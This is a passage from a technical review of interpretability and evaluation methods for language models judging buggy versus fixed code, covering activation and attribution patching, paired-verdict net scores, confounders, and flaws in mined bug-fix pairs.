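$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(c_{\text{pay},\,\geq}-c_{\text{pay},\,>}\big)-\big(c_{\text{more},\,\geq}-c_{\text{more},\,>}\big)\Big].$$

A model's general bias toward `>=` adds the same amount to both differences, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The same subtraction works for the changes a patch produces. Both names need the same number of tokens, and someone has to confirm that each one implies the intended behaviour.

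### Injecting averages and switching off features

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different input, from ablation, which replaces it with zero or an average. Several studies of code have used averages or single features instead of matched versions.

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) ran Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, on 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul. They averaged the activations from the safe functions and injected the average into runs on vulnerable ones. In layers 0 to 9, this changed fewer than 20% of the answers from "vulnerable" to "safe". At layer 14, it changed over 45%. Changing answers from "safe" to "vulnerable" required a much stronger injection.

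The study calls this activation patching but does not describe the two groups as matched pairs, so the injected vector also reflects other properties of the safe functions, such as their length and the projects they come from. With matched pairs, subtracting the average activation of the buggy versions from that of the fixed ones would remove the influence of these shared properties, but the result would still reflect the code that repairs tend to add. Injecting an unrelated vector of the same size would show how many answers change simply because the model was disturbed.

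Al Atiiq and colleagues also conclude that the model relies on "safety detectors", attention heads that respond to safe code, and answers "vulnerable" when they don't respond. If so, switching off one of the five heads that most favoured safe code should have made the model call more functions vulnerable. Instead, the model still recognised 95.1% of the safe functions it had previously classified correctly, but only 61.5% of the vulnerable ones. Perhaps disrupting the model makes it more likely to answer "safe", which would also explain why injecting the safe average was more effective than the reverse.

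*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the model is writing code, using transcoders, which are networks that imitate part of a layer with a small number of active features. In one binary search, the model had written `high = mid`, an error that can make the loop run forever. Setting one feature to zero made the model write `high = mid - 1` instead. The result is striking because the two outputs form a minimal pair. But it is one selected case, and the paper's interpretation of the feature as a "greedy matching" rule is hard to test with a single program.

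He and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise faulty lines from the way features influence each other. On Python, it ranked a faulty line above a correct one 79.9% of the time. Versions trained on Java or C++ scored only 55.4% and 53.2% on the same Python code, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o labelled these lines, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. Mined pairs with tests could provide more reliable labels, and would also show whether the binary-search feature responds when the model reads the error instead of writing it.

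A larger experiment shows why such interventions need controls. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features that were active more often before Gemma-2-2b wrote a correct solution than before it wrote a wrong one. Strengthening the best of these features repaired 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Removing its direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, while removing an unrelated feature's direction broke 19.0%.

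The control shows that the effect is not just general damage, but after the removal the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The direction may therefore be necessary for writing any code. To isolate correctness, an intervention would have to turn working solutions into plausible wrong ones, for example by changing `>=` to `>`.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every layer and position in a model takes a long time. A 300-token function in a 32-layer model has 9,600 combinations of layer and position, and each one needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from the two original runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation.

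Let $M(a)$ be the margin as a function of an activation $a$ in the destination run, and let $\delta$ be the source activation minus $a$. Patching measures $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. Attribution patching assumes that the margin changes along a straight line:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

If $M(a)=a^2$ and a patch changes $a$ from 1 to 3, the real effect is $9-1=8$. The slope at 1 is 2, so the linear estimate is $2\times2=4$, half the real effect.

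In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this error on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five model parts with the largest real effects, the error varied from 7.4% to 68.7% of the range of effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

The error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and a second-order term captures much of it:

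$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

where $H$ describes how the slopes themselves change. In the example, the extra term is $\tfrac12\times2\times2^2=4$, which makes the estimate exact. Computing it takes one more backward pass for each model part. For the misranked head in GPT-2, the correction raised the rank from 27th to 12th.

The size of the extra term relative to the first estimate can also serve as a warning. In the example it is $4/4=1$, so the first estimate could be badly wrong. In a test on Pythia-410M, a small open model, a limit of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that inaccurate. Correcting only the flagged parts can save most of the additional work. On one GPT-2 task, a stricter limit of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

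The correction can fail when the two activations are far apart. On one Pythia task it raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18.0%, but required more computation. This matters for code because Zhang and Wang tested only single-token changes. A repair that adds several lines may produce larger differences between the two runs, and the second-order error grows with the square of the difference. For mined pairs, it is therefore safest to use gradients only to choose candidate locations, and then to use real patches to measure the effects of those locations and a random sample of the rest.

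## Judging a model by its answers to both versions

Researchers can compare a model's answers to the two versions of any pair, even if the versions' tokens don't line up or the model's weights are not public, as with GPT-5.5. Activation patching requires the weights, and often tokens that line up.

The researcher asks the same question about each version in a separate run. Only the code changes between the two prompts, so this is an intervention on the input: repair the fault and see whether the verdict follows. If a model flags a version, it calls the code faulty, and if it clears a version, it calls the code sound. A pair then has four possible outcomes:

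| Buggy version | Fixed version | Outcome | Effect of the repair on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Cleared | Correct | The verdict follows the repair |
| Flagged | Flagged | Both flagged | None |
| Cleared | Cleared | Both cleared | None |
| Cleared | Flagged | Reversed | The verdict moves the wrong way |

Many models generate text partly at random, so a verdict can also change between two runs on identical code. Running one version of each pair twice shows how often this happens.

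### What guessing scores

Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags each version with probability $p$, independently of the other. This is the null model, the baseline that a real detector has to beat. For $p=0.8$ it gives:

| Outcome | Probability | With $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $p(1-p)$ | 0.16 |
| Both flagged | $p^2$ | 0.64 |
| Both cleared | $(1-p)^2$ | 0.04 |
| Reversed | $(1-p)p$ | 0.16 |

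F1 makes this detector look respectable. It finds a share $p$ of the buggy versions, and half of its alarms are right because half of all the versions are buggy, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot p\cdot\tfrac12}{p+\tfrac12}=\frac{2p}{1+2p}.$$

With $p=0.8$, that is $1.6/2.6\approx0.62$. Flagging everything raises it to 0.67.

Guessing also earns a pair-correct rate of 16% here, and 25% with $p=0.5$. But a guesser reverses as many pairs as it gets right, so the correct share minus the reversed share is zero for every $p$. This difference, the net score, also has a direct causal meaning. Let $C$, $V$ and $R$ be the shares of correct, both-flagged and reversed pairs. The detector flags a share $C+V$ of the buggy versions and $V+R$ of the fixed ones, and

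$$(C+V)-(V+R)=C-R.$$

The net score is therefore the average effect of the buggy code on the verdict, compared with the fixed code.

A net score of 10% could come from a detector that gets 10% of pairs right and reverses none, or from one that gets 35% right and reverses 25%. The second detector reacts to most edits, but often in the wrong direction. Because the net score hides this difference, studies should report all four shares.

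### What 68 models did with vulnerability pairs

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published the largest comparison of this kind. They tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs from their pooled set of C and C++ functions, and seven of those models on five other benchmarks as well. Each model judged every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are four of the results on the pooled set:

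| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table and the lowest pair-correct rate, because it flagged both versions of most pairs. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Opus 4.8 but reversed nearly six times as many as Opus did, so Opus has the higher net score.

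The same pattern held across the 42 combinations of seven models and six benchmarks. F1 correlated at +0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but at only +0.16 with the pair-correct rate. Ranking models by F1 therefore mostly ranks them by how readily they flag code.

For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval of the net score included zero. The repair may still have had an effect on them that was too small for the test to detect. If a model changes its verdict in 30% of pairs, the interval from 1,000 pairs extends about three percentage points either way. Thirty models scored clearly above zero, by 3 to 22 points, and one scored below it.

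For 64 of the 68 models, however, the answers to the two versions agreed more often than independent guesses would, and three of the other four flagged practically everything. Opus 4.8 flagged 63% of all versions. Independent guesses at that rate would agree in 53% of pairs, but Opus's answers agreed in 80%. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict.

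The text shared by both versions clearly matters more than the repair in most pairs, but "determines" is too strong for the 30 models whose verdicts responded to the repair. Some of the matching verdicts may be justified, since labels can be wrong and a fixed function can contain a second flaw. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs.

They also checked whether the scores depended on how they ran the test. Having another language model read the verdict from the full answer, instead of extracting it from a required line, changed the pair-correct rate by a median of 0.1 points. But the rate rose from 0.6% to between 16% and 18% for one model that wrote "vulnerable" almost every time, although its analysis often concluded otherwise. A limit on answer length can also matter. GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers when limited to 1,024 tokens, but always gave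 one when limited to 32,768. They used only one prompt, so a different wording might shift the flag rates.

Scores on such pairs have not risen much over time. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 2024 result in which GPT-4, told to reason step by step, got 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs right. The seven models they tested got 7 to 18% right on a sample from the same benchmark. Stronger models now exist, so these results don't show what the best current models can do.

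### More context for the detector

A function often lacks the information needed to tell whether it is vulnerable, so several teams have given detectors additional context. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) tests five systems that look up text about known vulnerabilities or similar pieces of code and add it to the prompt. The tests used PrimeVul's pairs and up to 22 open models. The best combination of system and model got about 22% of pairs right. Another had an F1 of 0.67 and a pair-correct rate of 0.00, the same scores a detector would get by flagging every function.

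Failure to find the right text explained only some of the errors. When Kaniewski and colleagues supplied ideal background knowledge instead of search results, the pair-correct rate was still only 51%.

*AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead supplies code from the rest of the repository. One language-model agent marks suspicious lines, and another follows the variables in those lines through other functions and files. A third agent argues for and against a vulnerability using only the collected code, and a fourth checks the argument. The added code can show facts that the function alone does not, such as whether a caller has already checked a value.

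AEGIS got 122 of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs right, compared with 96 for the best earlier system in the study. ReVD, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task, got only 78 right but has a higher net score:

| System | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 122 | 97 | 153 | 63 | 59 |
| ReVD | 78 | 244 | 103 | 10 | 68 |

Fang and colleagues attribute ReVD's higher net score partly to its readiness to flag, since a detector that flags nearly everything seldom reverses a pair. But such a detector also seldom gets a pair right, and the null model scores zero however often it flags. More importantly, AEGIS gave the two versions different verdicts in 185 pairs, and ReVD did so in only 88. A null model that flagged as often as AEGIS would get about 107 pairs right and reverse another 107. Most of AEGIS's 122 correct pairs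 are therefore not evidence of skill by themselves. The evidence is that it reversed only 63 pairs, far fewer than the null model would.

The difference between 59 and 68 is small enough to be due to chance. AEGIS gives users fewer false alarms, since it flagged 37% of the fixed versions and ReVD flagged 58%. A causal study would need to explain AEGIS's 63 reversals. Three of its four agents use random sampling, so running it twice on the same version would show how many of these reversals the repair caused.

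Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a far higher result, 64% of the same 435 pairs correct, for a multi-agent system that first writes down what the code is supposed to do. This fits the earlier point that a function's text often doesn't state the intention behind it.

### One version at a time, or both together

The Java pairs show how much the form of the question matters. Eslamloo and Roy gave three models each of the 340 real methods separately, named the exception in question and asked whether the method was defective:

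| Model | Buggy methods flagged | Fixed methods cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 15.9% | 53.5% |

GPT-5.5 missed only 4 of the 170 buggy methods and cleared 70 of the fixed ones. It must also have flagged the buggy method in at least 66 of those 70 pairs, so its pair-correct rate is between 38.8% and 41.2%. Its net score is 38.8%, well above any in the C and C++ study, although the faults, languages and prompts differ. The model picked out the buggy version in 98% of pairs when it was shown both versions together.

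These results don't contradict each other. Suppose a model's suspicion of a piece of code is a number $s$, and it flags the code when $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$. To get a pair right one version at a time, it needs

$$s(\text{buggy})>t\geq s(\text{fixed}),$$

whereas choosing between the versions requires only $s(\text{buggy})>s(\text{fixed})$. With scores of 0.90 and 0.85 and a threshold of 0.5, the model makes the right choice between them but flags both.

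A model given both versions also has more information, so the threshold is only part of the explanation. Whether an unchecked call to `name.trim()` is a defect depends on the callers, as with `slice_size`. If the other version adds a null check, the model can infer that the developer expected null values.

Naming the exception may also have made the models more likely to flag a method. A fixed method can still throw the same exception from another line or for another input, because Eslamloo and Roy required only that the repair remove the original trigger. A model that flags such a method may be right even though its answer counts as an error.

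Cichoń and Dmitruk tested whether a badly placed threshold was hiding a useful difference in the answers of six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model about the two versions separately and compared the probabilities of "yes". The vulnerable version had the higher probability in 45 to 55% of pairs, about what guessing would give, so a better threshold would not have helped these models.

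Which format to use depends on the claim being tested. Showing one version at a time measures how the fault affects the model's judgement of the code, and it provides the two separate runs that activation patching needs. Showing both versions together measures whether the model can recognise a repair. This is useful for reviewing patches, but a model looking for unknown bugs has no repaired version to compare with.

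### Whether the direction of a change matters

A diff also contains both versions and marks which came first. Nam and colleagues trained four models on ReDef to predict whether a change was defective, then tested two of them, CodeBERT and Qwen2.5-7B, with misleading information about the change. Swapping the added and deleted lines, for example, turns a repair that replaces `use(p)` with `if (p) use(p)` into the removal of a check. A model's prediction should then differ if it is based on what the change does.

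| Alteration | Applied to | F1 of CodeBERT | F1 of Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark random lines as changed | Training and test data | 0.352 → 0.353 | 0.342 → 0.333 |
| Swap "before" and "after" in half of the cases | Test data only | 0.352 → 0.354 | 0.338 → 0.339 |
| Reverse every "added" and "deleted" tag | Test data only | 0.395 → 0.392 | 0.354 → 0.341 |
| Swap the added and deleted blocks in half of the cases | Training and test data | 0.397 → 0.395 | 0.350 → 0.350 |

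Altering only the test data shows whether a trained model uses the direction of the change, and altering the training data as well shows whether the correct direction gave the model any advantage. F1 hardly changed in either case, and Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues.

The test is weaker than it looks for Qwen because the model could barely detect defective changes even without the alterations. About 23.6% of the changes in ReDef are defective, so calling every change defective gives an F1 of 0.38, higher than any of Qwen's scores. When Qwen called a change defective in the tagged diffs, it was right 25.8% of the time, only slightly above the base rate. Reversing the tags reduced this to 24.3%, removing most of that advantage, so Qwen may have made some use of the direction of the changes.

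The result for CodeBERT is more convincing. In the tagged diffs, 30.8% of the changes it called defective were defective, and the figure was 30.7% with the tags reversed. CodeBERT had learned something about defective changes, but it evidently hadn't learned it from which lines were new.

F1 is also an indirect measure here, because it can stay the same while many individual answers change in both directions. Reversing a change should alter its label only if exactly one version is faulty. This is true of 8,319 of ReDef's 13,432 changes, since the dataset also contains failed repairs and harmless improvements. A more direct test would compare how often the model's answer switches among those 8,319 changes with how often it switches among the others.

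### Edits that should leave success unchanged

A model that changes its verdict after a repair may do so after any edit, so harmless edits serve as a control. In `can_pay`, rewriting `balance >= price` as `price <= balance` should not change the verdict, but changing `>=` to `>` should. If a model changes its verdict after 25% of repairs and 20% of harmless edits, its response to the repairs is weak evidence that it recognises faults.

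Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, designed such edits for particular concepts. Their method, CACP, starts from correct solutions to programming exercises, not from repository code, and makes edits that preserve the program's behaviour. It can rename variables, swap two independent statements, negate the condition of an `if` and exchange its two branches, or rename a variable from the point where the program gives it a new value onwards.

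The researchers then removed the end of both the original and the edited program, had a model complete each one, and ran the tests. For example, one prompt might end with `if balance >= price:` and the other with `if balance < price:`. The model has to write the branch for a successful purchase first after `>=` and second after `<`. If it takes the condition into account, it should pass the tests both times.

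Hooda and colleagues scored each completion $A$ as 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it failed, and averaged the size of the change:

$$\text{average mutation effect}=E\big[\,|A(\text{edited})-A(\text{original})|\,\big].$$

Across ten models, the effect reached 34%. Swapping independent statements had the smallest effects overall, at 5 to 13%. The effect measures instability rather than loss of ability, because it counts changes in either direction. If an edit breaks ten completions out of 100 and repairs ten others, the effect is 20% although accuracy is unchanged.

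StarCoder's success rate fell by 16.9 percentage points when an edit replaced `>` with `<=`, but by only 1.5 points when an edit replaced `<=` with `>`. In the training data that the researchers examined, `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. A collection of bug pairs in which repairs always replace a common operator with a rare one could produce a similar difference for reasons unrelated to the bug.

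The ten models included Llama 2 and PaLM 2, which are now old. Some later models may be less fragile, since similar edits only slightly lowered the repair success of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in De Koning and colleagues' 2026 tests. But those tests measured net changes in success, so their results are not directly comparable with the CACP figures.

### Adjusting for confounders with statistics

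*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) introduced docode, an earlier method that compares buggy and fixed code as two groups and statistically corrects for differences between them. The researcher first draws a graph of assumed causes, in which the treatment is whether the code is buggy, the outcome is how well the model predicts the code's tokens, and the confounders are properties such as length and complexity.

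Suppose a model predicts 80% of tokens correctly in short functions and 60% in long ones, whether or not they have a bug. If 20% of the buggy functions and 60% of the fixed ones are short, the averages are 64% and 72%. The eight-point gap comes entirely from length, though it looks like an effect of the bug. Giving both groups the same mix of lengths, say 40% short, makes both averages 68%.

In general, with treatment $t$, outcome $Y$ and confounders $z$, the adjustment replaces the mix found in each group with the mix in the whole population:

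$$P(Y\mid t)=\sum_z P(Y\mid t,z)\,P(z\mid t)
\quad\longrightarrow\quad
P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(t))=\sum_z P(Y\mid t,z)\,P(z).$$

For buggy and fixed code, docode approximates this by matching examples whose confounders make them about equally likely to be buggy. It then tests the estimate with checks such as replacing the real labels with random ones, which should reduce the effect to zero, and adding a random confounder, which should leave the effect unchanged.

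Palacio and colleagues found that buggy code had no apparent causal effect on how well their models predicted tokens, even though the two were highly correlated. The models included recurrent networks and a GPT-2 model trained on Java, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The result also concerns token prediction, and a model can predict buggy code well yet identify the bug when asked.

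Another problem is that the confounders include the numbers of comparisons, return statements and `try` blocks, which repairs often change. If a developer fixes a crash by adding a null check, the extra comparison is part of the repair rather than a confounder. Adjusting for the number of comparisons removes some of the effect that the study is meant to measure. The refutation tests can't detect this mistake, because the adjusted estimate can be stable and still leave out part of the repair's effect.

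Matched pairs avoid much of this difficulty, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues could compare a model's token probabilities for the two versions directly.

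## What the quality of the pairs allows one to conclude

Flaws in a set of code pairs merely weaken a result if they average out over many pairs, but they produce a false result if they don't.

### Random flaws and systematic flaws

Suppose a researcher measures an activation in both runs of each pair and subtracts the fixed version's value from the buggy version's. Let $e$ be the share of pairs that contain no real fault contrast, for example because the commit was not a bug fix. Let $\varphi$ be the average contribution of the fault in the remaining pairs, and $\nu$ the average contribution, over all pairs, of everything else that differs. If these contributions simply add up, the expected mean difference is

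$$E[\bar d]=(1-e)\,\varphi+\nu.$$

If $n$ independent pairs have differences with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the mean difference is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Adding pairs therefore reduces the standard error, but it doesn't change $e$ or $\nu$.

With invented values of $\varphi=1.0$, $e=0.2$, $\nu=0.6$ and $\sigma=3$, the expected mean is $0.8+0.6=1.4$. With 100 pairs, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.0, which includes the fault's real contribution of 1.0. With 10,000 pairs, it runs from 1.34 to 1.46 and excludes the real contribution, because adding pairs reduces the random error but not the bias.

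If the incidental edits raised the activation as often as they lowered it, $\nu$ would be close to zero and the mean would settle at 0.8. The researcher would underestimate the effect of the fault but would not mistake something else for it. The effect of repair growth doesn't average out this way.

The same formula applies to a whole activation vector, such as a correctness direction. If the incidental component is at right angles to the fault component, the values above give a direction that is 37 degrees off, and collecting more pairs does not reduce this error. Raising $e$ to 0.5 increases the error to 50 degrees. Wrong labels therefore do more damage when the pairs also have a systematic flaw, and correcting labels helps even if the incidental edits stay. Reversed pairs are worse still, because each one subtracts the fault's contribution instead of adding nothing. If a share $r$ of the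 pairs is reversed, the factor $1-e$ becomes $1-e-2r$.

Fitting the direction differently doesn't solve the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that subtracting averages keeps every difference that recurs across the pairs. Principal component analysis, the main alternative, keeps only the axis along which the pairs' differences vary most, so it can miss the correctness difference altogether if length varies more than correctness does.

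Random differences also cancel in an average only if the researcher keeps their signs. To choose features for their bug classifiers, Melo and colleagues averaged the absolute difference between the two versions. If a feature has no link to bugs and its difference varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, that average is about 0.8 however many pairs there are. Ranking features by this average therefore favours those that fluctuate a lot. The classifier can learn to ignore the irrelevant ones, but they may take the place of better features.

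### Four versions instead of two

Joshi and colleagues give the general reason why more data of the same kind cannot separate two properties that always change together. If every pair of texts differs in both sentiment and topic, no method can determine from those pairs which internal difference belongs to which property. The dataset must also include examples in which one property changes without the other.

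Suppose a commit to `can_pay` corrects the operator and also renames `balance` to `funds`. The researcher can separate the two edits and run the model on all four versions of the code: with neither edit, with each one alone, and with both. The invented margins below are between `True` and `False` as the result of `can_pay(5, 5)`.

| Version | Edits made | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| `return balance > price` | Neither | −2.0 |
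| `return balance >= price` | Fault repaired | −0.5 |
| `return funds > price` | Incidental edit only | −1.2 |
| `return funds >= price` | Both | 1.0 |

The mined pair consists of the top and bottom rows, which differ by 3.0. Repairing the fault alone adds 1.5, and renaming alone adds 0.8. The remainder is the interaction, the extra effect of making both edits together:

$$1.0-(-0.5)-(-1.2)+(-2.0)=0.7.$$

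Because the two edits interact, the repair has no single effect, adding 1.5 to the margin with the old name and 2.2 with the new one. The model's answer changes to `True` only after both edits, so a study that recorded answers instead of margins would find no effect from the repair alone.

The design contains two proper minimal pairs, one for each name. If patching identifies the same layers and positions in both pairs, the result is less likely to depend on the name. The test from the commit should fail on both versions that use `>` and pass on both that use `>=`.

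*Extracting Concise Bug-Fixing Patches from Human-Written Patches in Version Control Systems* (2021) describes BugBuilder, a tool that can supply some of the missing versions. To isolate the repair, BugBuilder detects the refactorings in a fixing commit and applies them to the faulty code, which produces the version with only the incidental edit. It produced complete and concise patches for 40% of 809 commits in Defects4J, with a precision of 99%. Other incidental edits need manual work, and some versions cannot exist. For example, a developer may rename a variable that the repair introduced, and the buggy code does not contain that variable.

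Researchers need four versions of only a random sample of a hundred functions to see how large the incidental effect usually is. Subtracting the incidental effect from the total gives the effect of the repair in the edited code, which is $3.0-0.8=2.2$ in the example.

The three-version sets of snippets by Abdelsalam and colleagues come close to this design. They lack a fourth version with both changes, in which the word "odd" would again match code that tests for odd numbers. If accuracy recovered in that version, the conflict between word and code must have caused the errors, but if it stayed low, the models may simply find odd numbers harder. Both edits already preserve the token count, so the fourth version would align with the others.

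### Fault-only pairs that did not transfer

In August 2026, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the expectation that cleaner pairs give a better correctness direction, using four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each fault-only pair consists of a correct solution and a mutant of it. In the ordinary pairs, the incorrect program is a language model's separate attempt, which can differ from the correct solution in any way.

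On fault-only pairs that they had held back, the directions gave the correct program the higher score in 83.3% of cases for BigCodeBench and 71.6% for HumanEval. With one mutant per solution, guessing would give 50%. The researchers then used the same directions to choose the one correct program among four candidates for each exercise, where guessing gives 25%:

| Pairs used to fit the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
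|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Ordinary pairs from MBPP+, another set of exercises | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Ordinary pairs from exercises written by a model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Fault-only pairs from BigCodeBench | 19.6% | 29.8% |
| Fault-only pairs from HumanEval | 22.2% | 47.6% |

Accuracy was lower with fault-only pairs than with ordinary pairs from the same benchmark, by 37.1 points on BigCodeBench and 5.2 points on HumanEval. These figures are averages over the models and over several ways of prompting them and reading their activations.

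Part of the large drop comes from the choice of layer. The researchers had picked the layer that best separated the fault-only pairs, but a different layer ranks candidates better. When they chose the layer using some of BigCodeBench's own candidates, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%. Even the best layer gave only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for ordinary pairs, so the direction is also worse for this task. On HumanEval, choosing the layer this way made a difference of only one point.

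Unrealistic mutants could also be responsible. The mutation operators include replacing a condition with `True` and a return value with `None`, and such edits can look odd whatever the program is for. The high scores on held-back pairs show that the pairs contain a consistent signal. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that these scores also rule out malformed mutants, but the held-back mutants came from the same operators, so a direction that responded to traces of mutation would also score well. However, nearly the same operators did little harm on HumanEval, so lack of realism alone is an incomplete explanation.

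Ribeiro and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the direction captures a different property. Distinguishing a solution from an altered copy of itself may not be the same task as judging independent attempts. In one check that supports this, they fitted on all the mutants instead of one per exercise. Accuracy on held-out BigCodeBench pairs rose from 83.3% to 85.9%, but the score on candidates stayed at about 19%. The extra data made the estimate of the same signal more precise but no more useful, as one would expect if the mismatch were systematic.

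All four models chose the right BigCodeBench candidate less than 25% of the time, which is below chance, so the direction seems to favour something that is more common in wrong programs. This could be length. Statement deletion made many of the mutants shorter than the solution, so the direction may rate longer code as more correct, and a model's failed attempt can easily be longer than the reference solution, as in the exercise about odd values at even positions. The study did not test this possibility.

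Fault-only pairs also compare better with ordinary pairs than the BigCodeBench scores suggest. Ordinary pairs did well on BigCodeBench only when they came from BigCodeBench itself, so part of their 56.7% probably reflects features of that dataset. On HumanEval, fault-only pairs from HumanEval's own exercises did better than ordinary pairs from either outside source.

The result shows that accuracy on held-out pairs built the same way is weak evidence for a general representation of correctness. It does not justify going back to pairs that differ in many ways for a causal study. Fitting directions on real repairs, after removing their incidental edits, would help separate the effect of unrealistic mutants from the effect of judging an altered copy.

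### From decodable to general

Claims about what a model does internally come in several strengths, and each needs its own experiment:

| Claim about the fault | Experiment | Defects in the pairs that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable from the activations | Train a probe and test it on new pairs | Length or added checks that reveal the label; related pairs in training and test data |
| Sufficient when patched | Copy an activation from one version's run to the other's | Tokens that don't line up; incidental edits; one version familiar from training |
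| Necessary when removed | Remove the information and see what the model can no longer do | A direction that mixes the fault with other properties |
| General across bugs | Repeat the experiment on other kinds of bug and other projects | Filters that leave one kind of repair; few projects; shared origins |

A probe can succeed without the model using the information that the probe detects. Wrong labels offer a simple check on such a probe. If it responded only to the fault, it would have to guess on the share $e$ of pairs without one, so its expected accuracy could be at most

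$$(1-e)+\frac e2=1-\frac e2.$$

Risse and colleagues found that 39% of the labels in Big-Vul were correct, which puts the limit at 69.5%. A probe that scored 80% on such pairs would have to use something besides the labelled faults.

Patching shows that an activation can change the answer, even with a messy pair, because the researcher did intervene. But the defect in the pair limits what the researcher can say about the cause. In the example with four versions, suppose a patch between the top and bottom rows restores 1.5 of the 3.0 logits, a recovery score of 0.5. The patch would get this score if it restored the whole effect of the repair alone, which is 1.5, or if it restored the effects of the new name and the interaction, which add up to $0.8+0.7=1.5$.

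Large incidental edits also make gradient-based estimates of patching effects less reliable. If these edits double the difference between the pair's activations in every component, the main error that Zhang and Wang identified doubles as a fraction of the estimate.

To test whether the model needs the information, researchers have to remove it. Patching from the buggy run into the fixed one is a practical first test. Abdelsalam and colleagues ran this test but left removing individual model parts to later work.

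Removing a direction is informative only if the direction is specific to the property being studied. When Tahimic and Cheng removed a direction, the model often stopped writing code altogether. This may be because they chose the direction by comparing exercises the model solved with different exercises it failed, so the two groups also differed in subject and difficulty. The shares of solved and failed exercises in which the chosen feature was active differed by only 22 percentage points, with the higher share among solved exercises, and the feature mainly raised the probability of formatting tokens such as spaces, tabs and comments. With matched pairs, a researcher could require that removing the direction makes the model treat both versions alike and leaves its other coding abilities intact. Removing a direction fitted on the incidental edits would serve as a control.

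A general claim requires that the effect also hold for bugs that differ from those used to find it. The filters described earlier keep mostly small repairs in a single function, so even a perfect experiment on the resulting pairs supports only a claim about such repairs. The drop on BigCodeBench shows that a result can hold for new pairs of the same kind but fail for another kind of incorrect program.

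Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They judged the wording by the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes", so the figure doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong. It is safer to state the intervention and its scope, as in "Copying the layer 12 activation at the operator raised the margin by 1.5 on average in 200 single-operator bugs", than to write "Layer 12 encodes the bug", which claims much more.

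### Which units to resample

A patching study can produce thousands of scores from a few functions. The 720 patching comparisons by Abdelsalam and colleagues come from 45 sets of snippets, four models, two kinds of conflict and two patching directions. Adding another model would give 180 more comparisons but no new snippets, so the sample size for generalising to other code would still be 45.

Their tests of accuracy use the sets correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38 of the 45 questions correctly when text and code agreed, and 29 when the text was misleading. The outcome changed in nine sets, each time from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a result this one-sided would have a probability of $2\times(1/2)^9$, or 0.4%. The test leaves out the sets whose outcome did not change, because they provide no evidence about the direction of the effect.

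Pairs from real repositories are not independent of each other if they share a project. Melo and colleagues used 488 bugs from Defects4J, which covers 17 projects. Suppose the bugs were spread evenly, with about 29 per project, and the effects of two bugs from one project had a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average would then be

$$1+(28.7-1)\times0.1\approx3.8$$

times as large as for independent bugs. The 488 pairs would carry about as much information as 130 independent ones.

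Resampling whole projects takes this into account. The researcher draws projects at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. All pairs from a drawn project go into the sample, twice if the project comes up twice. The researcher then recalculates the result and repeats the procedure:

```python
results = []
for _ in range(1000):
    sample = []
    for project in random.choices(projects, k=len(projects)):
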